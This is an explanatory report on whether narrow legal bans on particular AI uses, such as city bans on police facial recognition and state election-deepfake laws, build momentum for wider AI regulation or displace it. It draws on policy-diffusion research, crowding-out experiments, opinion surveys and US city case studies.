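# Narrow bans on uses of AI and their effect on wider AI regulation

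## What is a narrow ban on an AI use, and what would make it a first step?

A narrow ban, or narrow application ban, legally prohibits one use of artificial intelligence but leaves the underlying technology lawful for other uses. San Francisco passed the best-known example in May 2019, when its Board of Supervisors barred the police and other city departments from using facial recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces. Shops and stadiums in the city could still use the software. Since then, lawmakers elsewhere have targeted election deepfakes (synthetic or altered audio, images or video that pass for recordings of a real person) and social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behavior. For more than a decade, diplomats have argued over weapons that select their own targets.

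Wider rules, meaning laws that cover many uses of AI at once or the development of AI models, have come more slowly. Their supporters disagree about whether narrow bans make wider rules more likely or use up the political will to pass them.

A narrow ban prohibits one use of a technology, while other bans remove a whole product. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, defend bans on AI systems by pointing to two product bans. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths, and the Food and Drug Administration later banned powdered gloves. Under a narrow ban, by contrast, a San Francisco police officer may still own a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation, ranks moratoriums as a step short of a ban, but a moratorium enacted by a legislature works as a narrow ban while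 it lasts. A company's pledge to stop selling facial recognition to the police is not a narrow ban, because no law holds the company to it, though a ban may well prompt such pledges.

### How bans differ from other AI rules

The usual alternative to banning a use is to permit it on conditions. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes this approach to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The supplier must assess the risks, keep records and make sure a human can oversee the system.

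Duties on model developers apply to the company that trains a general-purpose model (one able to perform many kinds of task), whatever customers later do with it. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it adversarially (try to make it misbehave) and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. South Korea combines conditions on uses and duties on developers in one regime. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes how that regime defines "high-impact" AI by field of use and "high-performance" AI partly by the same 10²⁶ threshold.

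A capability limit restricts what an AI model is able to do, rather than what people may do with it. An example would be a law against releasing any model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Campaigners asked for limits of this sort in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal for an international agreement by the end of 2026.

Existing law contains few bans on AI capabilities. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) read the legal and policy texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union but not the United States or China, and found 127 prohibitions that bear on general-purpose AI, not counting military rules. Ninety forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome, meaning a specified harm regardless of intent. About half of the bans on uses are binding,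 compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities, and none of the 127 defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect. This imbalance matters because an official can test for a capability before a model goes on sale, but can punish a forbidden use only after someone has committed it.

These tools can be used together. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, and others have argued for regulating what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, answers with the example of medicines. Drug companies must prove a medicine safe before they sell it, doctors must prescribe it properly, and patients may not resell it. Only the rule for patients resembles a narrow ban, and few people would accept it as a replacement for safety trials.

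### Four groups of bans

San Francisco was the first US city to ban facial recognition, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019). Berkeley, Cambridge and Boston followed, and some cities have since rolled back their bans.

Election deepfake laws date from the same year, when California and Texas passed the first two. By June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with such laws, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Strictly speaking, only Maryland, Minnesota and Texas have a narrow ban, because they prohibit certain election deepfakes even when labeled. The other 28 states require a disclosure, which is a condition on use, and in many of them a campaign can run a fabricated video as long as it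 carries a label. Laws on sexually explicit deepfakes have spread further, to 48 states, according to Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026).

The European Union put its bans inside a wider law, the AI Act. Article 5 prohibits practices including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of face images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The list took effect in February 2025 and has since grown. In *Addition to the AI Act* (April 2026), Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann welcomed a planned ban on non-consensual sexualised deepfakes. In December, the European Commission announced that the ban was in force (*AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*).

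The campaign against autonomous weapons has run since 2013 and has centered mostly on the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. It has not yet won a treaty. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that on November 21, 2026 the parties agreed to spend two years working on an international instrument. Some governments objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate".

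These bans bind different people and forbid different acts:

| Ban | Whom it binds | What it forbids | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco ordinance | Police and other city departments | Obtaining, keeping, accessing or using facial recognition, or information from it | Departments that hold the software certify their own compliance each year |
| Maryland, Minnesota and Texas election laws | People who publish campaign material | Publishing certain deceptive deepfakes, even with a label | Varies by state; Texas prosecutes it as a crime |
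| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Vendors and users of AI systems | Selling or using AI for a listed practice | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Proposed CCW instrument | States | Undecided | Undecided |

Bans within a group also differ in wording, which affects how much they change. ARTICLE 19 found that some US city bans cover only a department's own purchase and use, while others also forbid agreements under which an outside party runs the software for the city. City councils differ on whether a ban covers donated systems.

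It also matters who would notice a breach. Schwab and colleagues found that 56% of the 127 prohibitions they studied name nobody to detect one. Of the rest, only 14%, or about eight prohibitions, name a monitor other than the regulated party. Absolute bans, the kind campaigners usually ask for, are less likely than conditional ones to include a means of detection, and 27 of 39 have none.

### The two rival claims

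A wedge effect is how much a narrow ban raises the chance of wider rules, compared with no such ban. Displacement occurs when a narrow ban, or the campaign for it, makes wider rules less likely or weaker.

People who see narrow bans as a first step towards wider AI regulation argue first that such bans can be won. *Campaign against Deepfakes*, by ControlAI, a British campaign group worried mainly about superintelligence, reports that 64 UK legislators and a coalition of organisations, mostly from outside the AI-risk field, support the group's effort to outlaw deepfakes. That is an achievement for a small group, but a count of endorsements shows only how easy deepfakes are to oppose and doesn't tell us what the signatories would back next.

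People who see narrow bans as a first step also think that governments learn to regulate AI by regulating some of it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives China as an example. China began with rules for recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis" (deepfake technology). It set up a registry of algorithms in 2021 and later extended it to frontier models, and by 2023 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences was circulating a draft of a general AI law. The example only partly supports the idea, because the early rules mostly set conditions rather than banning uses, and the academy's draft was not a statute. Randolph and Rotenberg are optimistic for a different reason. They argue that an impact assessment, a standard device in wider AI rules, matters only if the assessor can answer "no-go", so any serious wider law should include a power to prohibit.

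Those who fear displacement reply that attention is scarce and that a ban lets lawmakers say they have acted. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden, 2006) describes a similar worry in its study of how smoking restrictions spread from US cities to states. Local laws could make a state law more likely, which the paper calls a "snowball effect", or less likely, which it calls a "pressure valve effect". The pressure valve effect occurs when the people who most want action win it in their own towns and turn to other matters, and state legislators with little time conclude that the issue is closed.

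ARTICLE 19 supports bans but warns that campaigning for one can lead to permissive legislation. Where officials intend to use the technology anyway, one campaigner said, calling for a ban can be "the end of the conversation". Wider regulation can also be displaced through preemption, in which a higher government's law cancels or forbids rules made by lower governments. For example, a national statute containing one narrow ban could override stronger state laws.

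Both claims can be true at once. Shipan and Volden point out that a local law may both raise and lower the pressure for a state law, and that if the two effects cancel out, a researcher who looks only at the average will find no effect.

### Three tests

Spillover is any effect of a ban outside its own scope: on other places, other uses, company policy or public opinion. If narrow bans work as a wedge, lawmakers who have dealt with one use should move on to others, and public support for general AI law should rise. Repeals, preemption or a loss of public interest would suggest that narrow bans displace wider regulation. The copying of a ban from state to state proves less than campaigners tend to assume. Thirty-one states have election deepfake laws, for example, but that pattern fits either claim. Extending a ban to new people or new uses is better evidence of a wedge. *Momentum builds to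 ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) reports that a majority of the New York City Council backed bills to stop businesses open to the public from scanning customers' faces. Those bills would extend the idea of a face-scanning ban from police to shops and arenas.

A workaround is a way to get the banned result by other means, such as a partner agency, a substitute tool or an exemption. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats workarounds as the normal result of rules aimed at particular applications, with the risk moving to unregulated fields and less visible actors. In *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) argue that a narrow legal definition of AI lets a liar tell the same lie with another tool, while a broad one also covers ordinary photo editing.

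A workaround shows only that a narrow ban has a gap. The ban is a first step if lawmakers learn from the gap and write a broader rule to close it. If they leave the gap open and keep citing the ban as protection, the ban has displaced the broader rule that would have worked.

Precedent is a legal text, court ruling or argument from one ban that someone reuses to justify or draft another rule. If drafters copy a definition from a city ordinance into a general AI statute, or later defenders of a ban rely on a judgment that upheld an earlier one, that is evidence that the earlier ban was a first step. Precedent can also work against wider regulation. A court may strike down one ban on grounds that threaten the next, drafters may copy a generous exemption along with the prohibition, and a minister may argue that an existing ban makes further law unnecessary. This is the easiest of the tests to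 apply, because borrowed wording can be traced through documents.

### The counterfactual problem

Suppose a city bans police use of facial recognition and three years later passes a general law on AI in city government. The ban may not have led to the law, because a city that bans facial recognition was already inclined to regulate and might have passed the general law anyway. The wedge effect is the difference the ban made to later regulation, and nobody can observe what the city would have done without the ban.

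Comparing cities with and without bans can be badly misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 20 of 100 cities are keen on regulating technology and 80 are not. Half of the keen cities pass a ban, and 40% of the keen cities later pass a wider law, whether or not they had a ban. Among the other cities, 5% pass a ban and 5% pass a wider law, again with no link between the two. On average, 14 cities pass bans, and 30% of those later pass a wider law, compared with about 9% of the 86 cities without bans. Cities with bans are more than three times as likely to adopt wider rules, even though the bans have no effect.

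San Francisco's ban raises this difficulty. The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*, published at the time of the 2019 vote, urged other communities to follow. It also noted that Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, were already considering bans, and that polls showed California voters strongly favoured limits on government surveillance. Berkeley then passed its own ban, which San Francisco's may have sped up or not affected.

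The bias can also hide a wedge effect or mimic displacement. A legislature that cannot agree on a general AI law may pass a deepfake ban because it is the only AI measure with enough support. An observer who sees no wider law follow might blame the ban, even though the deadlock came first.

Researchers have partial remedies for the selection problem. Shipan and Volden followed all 50 states from 1975 to 2000 and adjusted for factors including the strength of health and tobacco lobbyists, the share of adults who smoked, the government's ideology and what neighbouring states had done. They warn that any omitted factor that influences both city and state lawmakers will distort the result. No one has 25 years of AI bans to analyse this way, so researchers have to study individual cases, checking whether a second city had drafted a bill before the first one voted, whose wording it used, and what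 reasons its legislators gave. Survey experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers can tell randomly chosen people about a ban and compare their support for wider rules with everyone else's. But these experiments measure opinion, and a change in survey answers may not change how legislators vote.

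## How could one ban make wider AI rules more or less likely?

A ban directly affects only the use it forbids. It can affect wider rules only through people, such as campaigners who have gained allies, officials who have hired engineers, legislators who think the ban is enough, or voters who have read about a fake video. Each of these routes has several steps, and it fails if any step fails.

### How a ban could build momentum

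Winning a ban takes an alliance, which can also help to pass wider rules. Suppose a civil-liberties group, a tenants' union and a church network spend two years trying to stop a city's police from scanning faces. By the end they have a lawyer who can draft an ordinance, a list of council members who kept their word and some reason to trust one another. If one of them then proposes a law on all the algorithms the city uses, the second campaign should be easier. But the partners agreed only about face scanning, perhaps for different reasons, and they may not agree about other uses, such as software that allocates school places. An alliance is often broad because its demand is narrow, so the size of the coalition behind a ban is a poor guide to how many of its members will support a wider law.

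A ban may also make wider rules more likely if it creates an office to enforce it. That office needs staff who can tell whether a camera system performs facial recognition, write guidance and answer complaints. A legislature that later considers a general law can give the work to people who already understand the technology, and the office will probably welcome a larger remit. Many bans, however, name nobody to detect breaches, so they create no such office. Even an enforced ban may teach officials less than a licensing scheme would, because licensing inspectors see working systems every week, while a ban that everyone obeys leaves little to inspect.

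A ban can also spread when other jurisdictions copy it, which takes little further effort from the first city. The first legislature drafts the text and finds out whether anyone sues. Later ones can reuse the wording and, if the feared consequences did not occur, cite that as evidence. If enough places copy the ban, companies face many slightly different rules, and some will ask the national government for a single one. That can lead to a wider law or to preemption of the local rules.

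Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way a policy, once enacted, changes what groups want and what they can do, and so shapes the politics of the next policy. Paul Pierson set out the idea in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). A public pension, for example, gives retired people a benefit to defend and a reason to organise. *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (Michael Pahle and colleagues, 2018) applies similar reasoning to climate policy, drawing on Germany and California to argue that an early measure can remove the obstacle to a stricter one. Support for renewable power lowered its price and built up an industry that wanted more of it, which made tougher targets easier to pass.

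An AI ban fits this pattern less well than a subsidy does. Recipients of a subsidy know they benefit, but people whose faces a ban stops the police from scanning may never notice, and no industry earns money from faces not being scanned. A ban creates an organised constituency mainly when firms sell products that help others comply, such as deepfake detection, or when companies that already comply want their rivals bound too.

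Passing a narrow ban first also helps a wider AI law only if the ban removes whatever is blocking that law. A ban may well help if legislators hesitate over a general law because they have never regulated AI. But if they hesitate because the law would be expensive for industry, a ban on police face scanning does not reduce that expense.

### How a ban could displace wider rules

The simplest way a ban could make wider AI rules less likely is the "pressure valve" effect that Shipan and Volden described for smoking laws. After a scandal, even if nobody opposes wider rules, legislators may ban the use of AI that caused it and spend the time they had set aside for AI on something else.

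A ban can also split the votes for a wider law. Suppose a legislature has 100 members and a general AI law needs 51 votes. Thirty-five members want the general law for its own sake. Another 20 care only about deepfakes, but will back the general law if it is the only way to get a deepfake ban. The law passes with 55 votes. But if someone first introduces the deepfake ban as a separate bill and it passes, the 20 no longer have a reason to back the general law. It is left with 35 votes, even though no member has changed their mind about AI. To make up the loss, the experience of passing the ban would have to win over 16 members who had no interest in general rules before.

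Supporters of wider rules therefore have a reason to keep a popular ban inside the larger bill, as the European Union did when it put its prohibitions in the AI Act. But if the larger bill fails, the ban fails too.

Policy feedback can strengthen opponents as well as supporters. A ban on police facial recognition takes a tool from police departments and sales from vendors, and they notice the loss, while each person who walks past a camera gains only a little. If these opponents form an association to repeal the ban, it will still have its staff and donors when a general law comes up. Even a campaign for a ban that never passes may alarm an industry enough to make it organise.

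Another danger is that weak rules can make a practice legitimate, as the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues argue in *Against AI Half Measures*. They use "half measures" to mean tools such as transparency requirements, bias testing and ethical principles. They consider these necessary but insufficient, because relying on them means assuming that someone will build and use the system.

An invented case shows how legitimation works. A police department uses facial recognition to search photographs and is nervous because its legality is unclear. The city then requires a published policy, a bias audit and an annual report. Once the department complies, it has written authority, a trained team and a contract it has paid for. A later council that wants to end the practice has to take away something the city approved.

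This argument favors bans over conditions, but it also applies to narrow bans, because few bans are free of conditions. A ban with an exemption for serious crime gives the police permission to search faces for serious crime. And once a legislature has listed the forbidden uses, the vendor of an unlisted one can fairly claim that lawmakers looked at AI and left that product alone. How much harm this does depends on the drafting. A clause stating that the list implies no approval of other uses would weaken the vendor's argument, but a busy legislator might still believe it.

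### When the ban helps and the campaign hurts

The remaining worry is that a campaign for a ban takes money and staff that an organisation could use for other work, and the campaign may fail. So campaigning for a ban can be a mistake even if the ban would be useful once passed.

Three quantities make this precise. Let W be the wedge effect in percentage points; a negative W means that the ban itself displaces wider rules. Let p be the chance that the campaign wins the ban, and let c be the number of points the same effort would have added to the chance of wider rules if the organisation had spent it elsewhere, for instance on lobbying for a general law. Then

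net effect of the campaign = p × W − c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign for a ban has a 60% chance of winning (p = 0.6), that a win would make wider rules 5 percentage points more likely (W = 5), and that the campaign gives up 4 points whether or not it wins (c = 4). The campaign adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 points on average and gives up 4, so it leaves wider rules 1 point less likely, even though the ban itself is a wedge. With these values of W and c, the campaign needs an 80% chance of winning to break even.

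| Invented case | p | W | c | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | +5 | 4 | −1 |
| The ban is almost sure to pass | 0.9 | +5 | 4 | +0.5 |
| The effort had no other use | 0.6 | +5 | 0 | +3 |
| The ban closes the issue | 0.6 | −5 | 0 | −3 |

Much of the disagreement about narrow bans is probably about how much effort they divert from work on wider rules, even when people argue as if it were about how a ban itself affects the chance of wider rules. A parent who joins a campaign because classmates made a fake nude of their daughter would not otherwise have worked on training thresholds, so their effort takes almost nothing away from the wider cause. A policy lawyer at an organisation worried about superintelligence might well have spent the year on those thresholds. The same campaign can therefore be a good use of time for some groups but not for others.

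The formula leaves out the effects, good or bad, that a losing campaign can have. If defeat lowered the result by 2 points by teaching opponents to organise, the starting case would fall from −1 to −1.8. The formula also counts only the effect on wider rules, but preventing false arrests is a good reason for a city to pass a ban, whatever happens to AI law in general.

### Does a small measure cost a larger one support?

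Nobody can look up W, but experiments can test whether offering people an easy measure makes them less willing to support a demanding one, which is one part of W. Much of this work comes from climate policy, where researchers call the effect crowding out.

In six experiments published in 2019, behavioural scientists compared support for a carbon tax with and without a "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that forbids nothing and costs people little. In the first experiment, 201 participants recruited from an online marketplace for small paid tasks read about a tax of $40 on each ton of carbon and a nudge that would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. They then imagined being policymakers. Half could pass the tax or do nothing, and 70% passed it. The other half could pass the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55% passed the tax, alone or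 with the nudge.

The later experiments varied the set-up, and the effect was not equally strong in all of them:

| Test | Participants | Tax support without the nudge, or before it | Tax support with the nudge, or after it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| Direct repeat | 401 | 72% | 63% | No |
| Repeat, with the tax's costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% | No |
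| Costs stressed, green nudge on offer | 402 | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Costs stressed, retirement-saving nudge on offer | 400 | 44% | 44% | No |
| Decision on the tax first, or on the nudge first | 409 | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Same comparison among policy-school alumni | 321 | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Same comparison in the final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% | No |

Pooled across the climate tests, the effect was about 0.3 standard deviations, which is modest but clearly different from zero. It also appeared among the policy-school alumni, more than half of whom had worked in jobs that influenced public policy. Deciding on the nudge first made people less willing to pass the tax, but deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. If that carries over to AI, proposing the general law before the ban would not reduce support for the ban.

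The last experiment also tested two remedies. Among participants who read, before deciding on either policy, that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who considered the nudge without this information. Telling people that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes worked equally well (73%). Support for the nudge itself fell only from 82% to 79% when people learned how little it would do, which suggests that people can support a measure while knowing its effect is small.

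A narrow AI ban differs from a nudge because it compels somebody. But most voters give up nothing under a ban on deepfakes or police face scanning, while a general AI law may come with warnings about prices, jobs or falling behind other countries. The choice between them resembles the choice between an easy nudge and a painful tax. The retirement-saving result suggests that the danger is limited, because a nudge aimed at a different problem did no harm. On this reading, a deepfake ban threatens a broader law on AI in elections more than it threatens safety rules for the largest models, unless voters see AI as a single problem and think the ban has dealt with it.

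The experiments asked people to imagine making policy, without the committees, lobbyists and calendar of a real legislature. Chater and Loewenstein (2022) nonetheless draw on this line of research in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* to warn that social scientists who work on changing individual behaviour should consider how their work affects the prospects of changing the system. In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues proposed as a mechanism that individual and systemic measures compete for the limited attention of the public and policymakers.

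Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, tested whether seeing individual measures lowers support for systemic ones and found no such effect in either of two experiments. In the first, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students each rated ten climate policies. Some saw eight individual measures and two systemic ones, some saw the reverse, and some saw an equal mix. The second experiment, with about 625 Australian adults, was a stronger test. One group saw only individual measures, another saw only systemic ones, and a third took a science quiz, and every policy concerned energy. Participants put more responsibility on governments than on individuals and saw little conflict between the two kinds of measure.

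The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. In the carbon tax experiments, people could pass a nudge when they decided about the tax. Ghasemi and colleagues had people rate policies for effectiveness and then asked about their support. Small measures may reduce support for larger ones when people can pass them, but not when people only read about them. Legislators can usually pass the small measure, so the carbon tax experiments are probably the better guide to their behavior.

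*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) reviews the climate research and concludes that crowding-out effects are often small and that campaigners can avoid them. Raimi's recommendations include saying accurately how much a small step will achieve and presenting it as part of a larger goal, both of which carry over easily to AI bans. Appeals to save energy to help the environment can raise support for environmental policy, whereas appeals to save money can lower it or leave it unchanged, presumably because a cheaper electricity bill has no obvious connection with a carbon tax.

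Raimi also advises choosing small steps that resemble the larger policy, which seems to contradict the retirement-saving result. The two are consistent if a small measure competes with the larger policy only when both address the same problem and people don't see them as serving one purpose.

A legislator who votes for a deepfake ban wants credit for dealing with deepfakes. A campaign that follows this advice and keeps repeating how little the ban covers makes that credit harder to claim. Following the advice may also lower p.

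Enacting one narrow rule sometimes makes people more willing to accept others. Researchers who studied the United Kingdom's small charge on plastic bags found that it raised public support for charges on plastic bottles, excess packaging and fuel use. Unlike the laboratory studies, this evidence comes from a real policy. But a ban on police facial recognition may not have the same effect, because most people will never encounter it, whereas shoppers encountered the bag charge every week.

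### What people want after reading about a misuse

In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025) report three preregistered studies, including experiments, of American opinion on campaign uses of AI in the spring and summer of 2024. In a survey of 1,199 people, about 72% were worried by deepfakes that attack an opponent, compared with 50% for software that plans which doors volunteers should knock on.

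The second study was an experiment with 1,985 people in four groups. One group read that candidates of all parties use AI to make fictional videos of their opponents. Another read about AI that drafts emails and speeches, a third about AI that tailors messages to voters, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about AI policy, including whether governments should immediately stop the development, training and use of powerful AI systems for the time being. In the control group 29% agreed, compared with 38% of those who had read about the fictional videos.

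That is a large shift for a few sentences of text, and it concerns a much wider demand than a rule about campaign videos. The other answers suggest a smaller effect. On a seven-point scale, the fake-video text raised support for stricter oversight of AI in elections by 0.61 points, but support for stricter AI regulation in general by only 0.20 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). Anger about a misuse did extend to wider regulation, but the effect weakened as the questions moved away from elections.

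About 32% of the group that read about emails and speeches wanted a halt, and the gap between that group and the fake-video group was not quite significant either (p = 0.062). Some of the rise in support for a halt may come from learning that campaigns use AI at all.

In the third study, Jungherr and colleagues tested whether voters punish a party for making fake videos. They recruited 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, and told some of them that one particular party was making the videos. Respondents disapproved of the practice but did not rate the party responsible lower. Equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is too small to matter, ruled out a drop larger than about 0.2 standard deviations.

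Support for a halt rose significantly only among Democrats. Their support started at 28% and rose by 12 points when the culprits were Republicans and by 7 when the culprits were Democrats. Support changed by 3 or 4 points among independents and by 0 or 5 among Republicans, too little to distinguish from chance.

These results give mixed support to the idea that narrow campaigns build momentum for wider rules. Publicising a misuse can increase support for much wider limits on AI, whether or not a ban passes. But a party can make a fake video and lose no votes while people blame AI, which gives politicians little reason to act on the public's anger. If that anger is mostly on one political side, the coalition it produces may be too partisan to pass a general law.

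Jungherr and colleagues tested the effect of exposure to a misuse of AI, but they did not tell participants that a legislature had outlawed anything. Their texts resemble the early part of a campaign, when activists are publicising a harm. After a ban passes, people learn both that the harm happened and that the government stepped in. That might reassure them, as the pressure valve idea suggests, or it might persuade them that governments can regulate AI after all.

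To find out, researchers would need another group that reads about the fake videos and also reads that their state has banned such videos. The ban would have reduced demand for wider rules if this group supported a general AI law less than people who read only about the videos, and increased it if the group supported the law more.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) offers indirect evidence on this question. It analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, using a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which answers depend on which others. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. This result would be expected if people's demand for more rules depends on whether they think the rules are sufficient.

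But the survey can't show which way the influence runs. People who dislike regulation are likely to call any rules too strict, while people who find the AI Act appropriate may favour legal requirements because the Act contains them.

The broadest evidence suggests that the public needs little persuading to support AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents in all seven countries supported regulating AI. In the main experiment, they chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals whose features varied at random, which shows how much each feature affected the choice. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first. That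 effect was about four times as large as the effect of whether government or companies would regulate, or of whether regulation would be national or international.

The preference for safety was almost the same for proposals on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. If people already want similar things across different uses, they don't need a ban on one use to make them want rules on the others, and a coalition built around policing could in principle go on to campaign about the workplace without losing public support.

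Some preferences depended on how AI was used. Respondents wanted governments rather than companies in charge of AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between the two for AI in the workplace. They cared most about international rules when the subject was war. When a campaign moves from one use to another, its supporters may therefore still care about safety but no longer agree about who should regulate.

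Lundgren and Tallberg also compared respondents who combined high education, high income and a managerial or professional job with everyone else. This elite group, which would include most legislators, preferred safety to innovation too, but less strongly.

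## Did city bans on facial recognition spread and last?

In the seven years since San Francisco's ban on facial recognition, other American cities copied it quickly until the end of 2021 and then almost stopped. Most of the bans have lasted. The evidence that they led to wider rules is weaker, partly because some cities adopted the wider rules first.

### What San Francisco passed

San Francisco's ban on facial recognition grew out of a 2009 incident in which an automated license plate reader wrongly flagged Denise Green's car as stolen, and six police officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city spent $500,000 settling the lawsuits and re-examined its surveillance policy, according to Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*. That review led to the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance of May 2019, which includes the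 ban along with other measures.

The wider part is a surveillance-approval ordinance, which requires police and other departments to get permission before they acquire a new surveillance tool. Departments that already own such equipment must propose rules for using it, and the city must audit all of it every year. The rules for facial recognition are stricter: departments may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or information that comes from it, in the wording that Davis Wright Tremaine quoted. A ban on buying alone would let a department keep software it already had, or log in to another agency's system.

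Ordinances requiring approval for surveillance technology are older than the bans. When San Francisco voted on its ban, six other Northern California municipalities had recently tightened their rules on surveillance technology. In Oakland, the police already needed approval from the city's Privacy Advisory Commission to buy any technology. The police chief asked the council to rely on that rule instead of a ban, Security Magazine reported. The council banned facial recognition anyway in July 2019, although no city department was using it. So the bans did not cause these wider rules in the Bay Area, and may have resulted from them.

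DeGroff and Cahn (2021), in *New CCOPS on the Beat*, thought the early approval ordinances were giving the public more insight into tools many residents didn't know their police had. This was an early assessment by sympathetic observers (Cahn founded a group that campaigns against surveillance).

### How far the bans spread

Roughly 18 US cities had banned facial recognition by the end of 2020, and five more did so in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. The article reports no new bans in 2022 or 2023, but it omits Anchorage, Alaska, which banned the technology by 10 votes to 1 in April 2023 (Anchorage Assembly, *Assembly Approves Ban on Facial Recognition Technology*, 2023).

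Other tallies are lower. Vice's *Facial Recognition Is Racist. Why Aren't More Cities Banning It* counted Minneapolis's February 2021 ban as the 16th by a city. In May 2022, Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* counted 17 partial or total local bans. The counts probably differ because only some include moratoriums and partial bans, but they all show rapid growth from 2019 to 2021 and very little afterwards.

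The most detailed list of local bans, in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025), covers fifteen cities and towns and one county. Six of the bans date from 2019, six from 2020 and four from 2021. Nine of the sixteen places are in California or Massachusetts, which suggests that bans spread mainly between places that already had similar political leanings.

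There is good evidence that cities copied from one another. Jackson, Mississippi, named San Francisco, Somerville and Oakland in its 2020 resolution, and Anchorage's sponsors drew on Oakland and the two Portlands, in Oregon and Maine. Drafters also borrowed wording. In December 2021, Worcester, Massachusetts, forbade its departments to "obtain, retain, request, access, or use" facial recognition, which is San Francisco's list with one verb added. Oakland's definition of the technology and the one in a surveillance bill introduced in Anchorage in 2026 both begin "an automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying an individual".

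So the bans set a precedent, at least as models for other bans. But some of their shared wording may come from shared advisers. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union helped draft San Francisco's law, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation has published advice on what a ban should contain. If a national group takes the same text to every sympathetic council, the first city's vote may matter less than it appears to.

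Some of these bans also required little change. Anchorage's police, like Oakland's, said they weren't using the technology when the city banned it, according to Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage Assembly heavily limits city use of facial recognition technology* (2023). Minneapolis gave up more. Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police* reported that the city's police had used the county's system 237 times in five years. Banning something the police don't do meets little opposition, which helps a ban pass and last, but it gives a council little practice in overruling its police department.

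In Detroit, by contrast, years of organising did not produce a ban on facial recognition, which police had used since 2017. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) quotes the activist Tawana Petty's testimony when the council took up the matter in September 2020. She complained that the technology was "being banned in predominately white cities" while Detroit used it on Black residents. Jackson, a majority-Black city that had passed its ban a month earlier, was an exception.

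Few city councils extended bans on facial recognition from government to business. Portland, Oregon, forbade private companies to use it in places open to the public in September 2020. Baltimore's council followed in 2021 with a measure that covered private use but would expire at the end of 2022 unless members voted to extend it, according to Security Today's *Baltimore Council Says No to Facial Recognition* (2021).

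### States, Congress and vendors

Local bans came before state laws in Maine and Massachusetts. Portland, Maine, banned facial recognition in August 2020 and three months later gave people a right to at least $1,000 if city police scanned them illegally. In 2021 Maine barred most government use but let police investigating serious crimes ask the FBI or the state's motor vehicle bureau for a search. At least five Massachusetts municipalities had bans when the state legislature passed its law at the end of 2020. That law usually requires police to get a court order before requesting a search, but it does not ban the technology.

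Shipan and Volden's "snowball effect" predicts this order of events, though the police reform movement of 2020 could also explain it. Vermont acted without earlier city bans. In October 2020 it barred police from using the technology until the legislature decides otherwise, and no Vermont city is on Tracol's list.

Members of Congress introduced a bill for a federal moratorium in 2021 and again in March 2023, but neither version passed. A rival bill from October 2022 would have let police run facial recognition searches with a warrant based on probable cause that the person had committed a serious violent felony. Tracol thought none of the bills could pass without cooperation between the parties.

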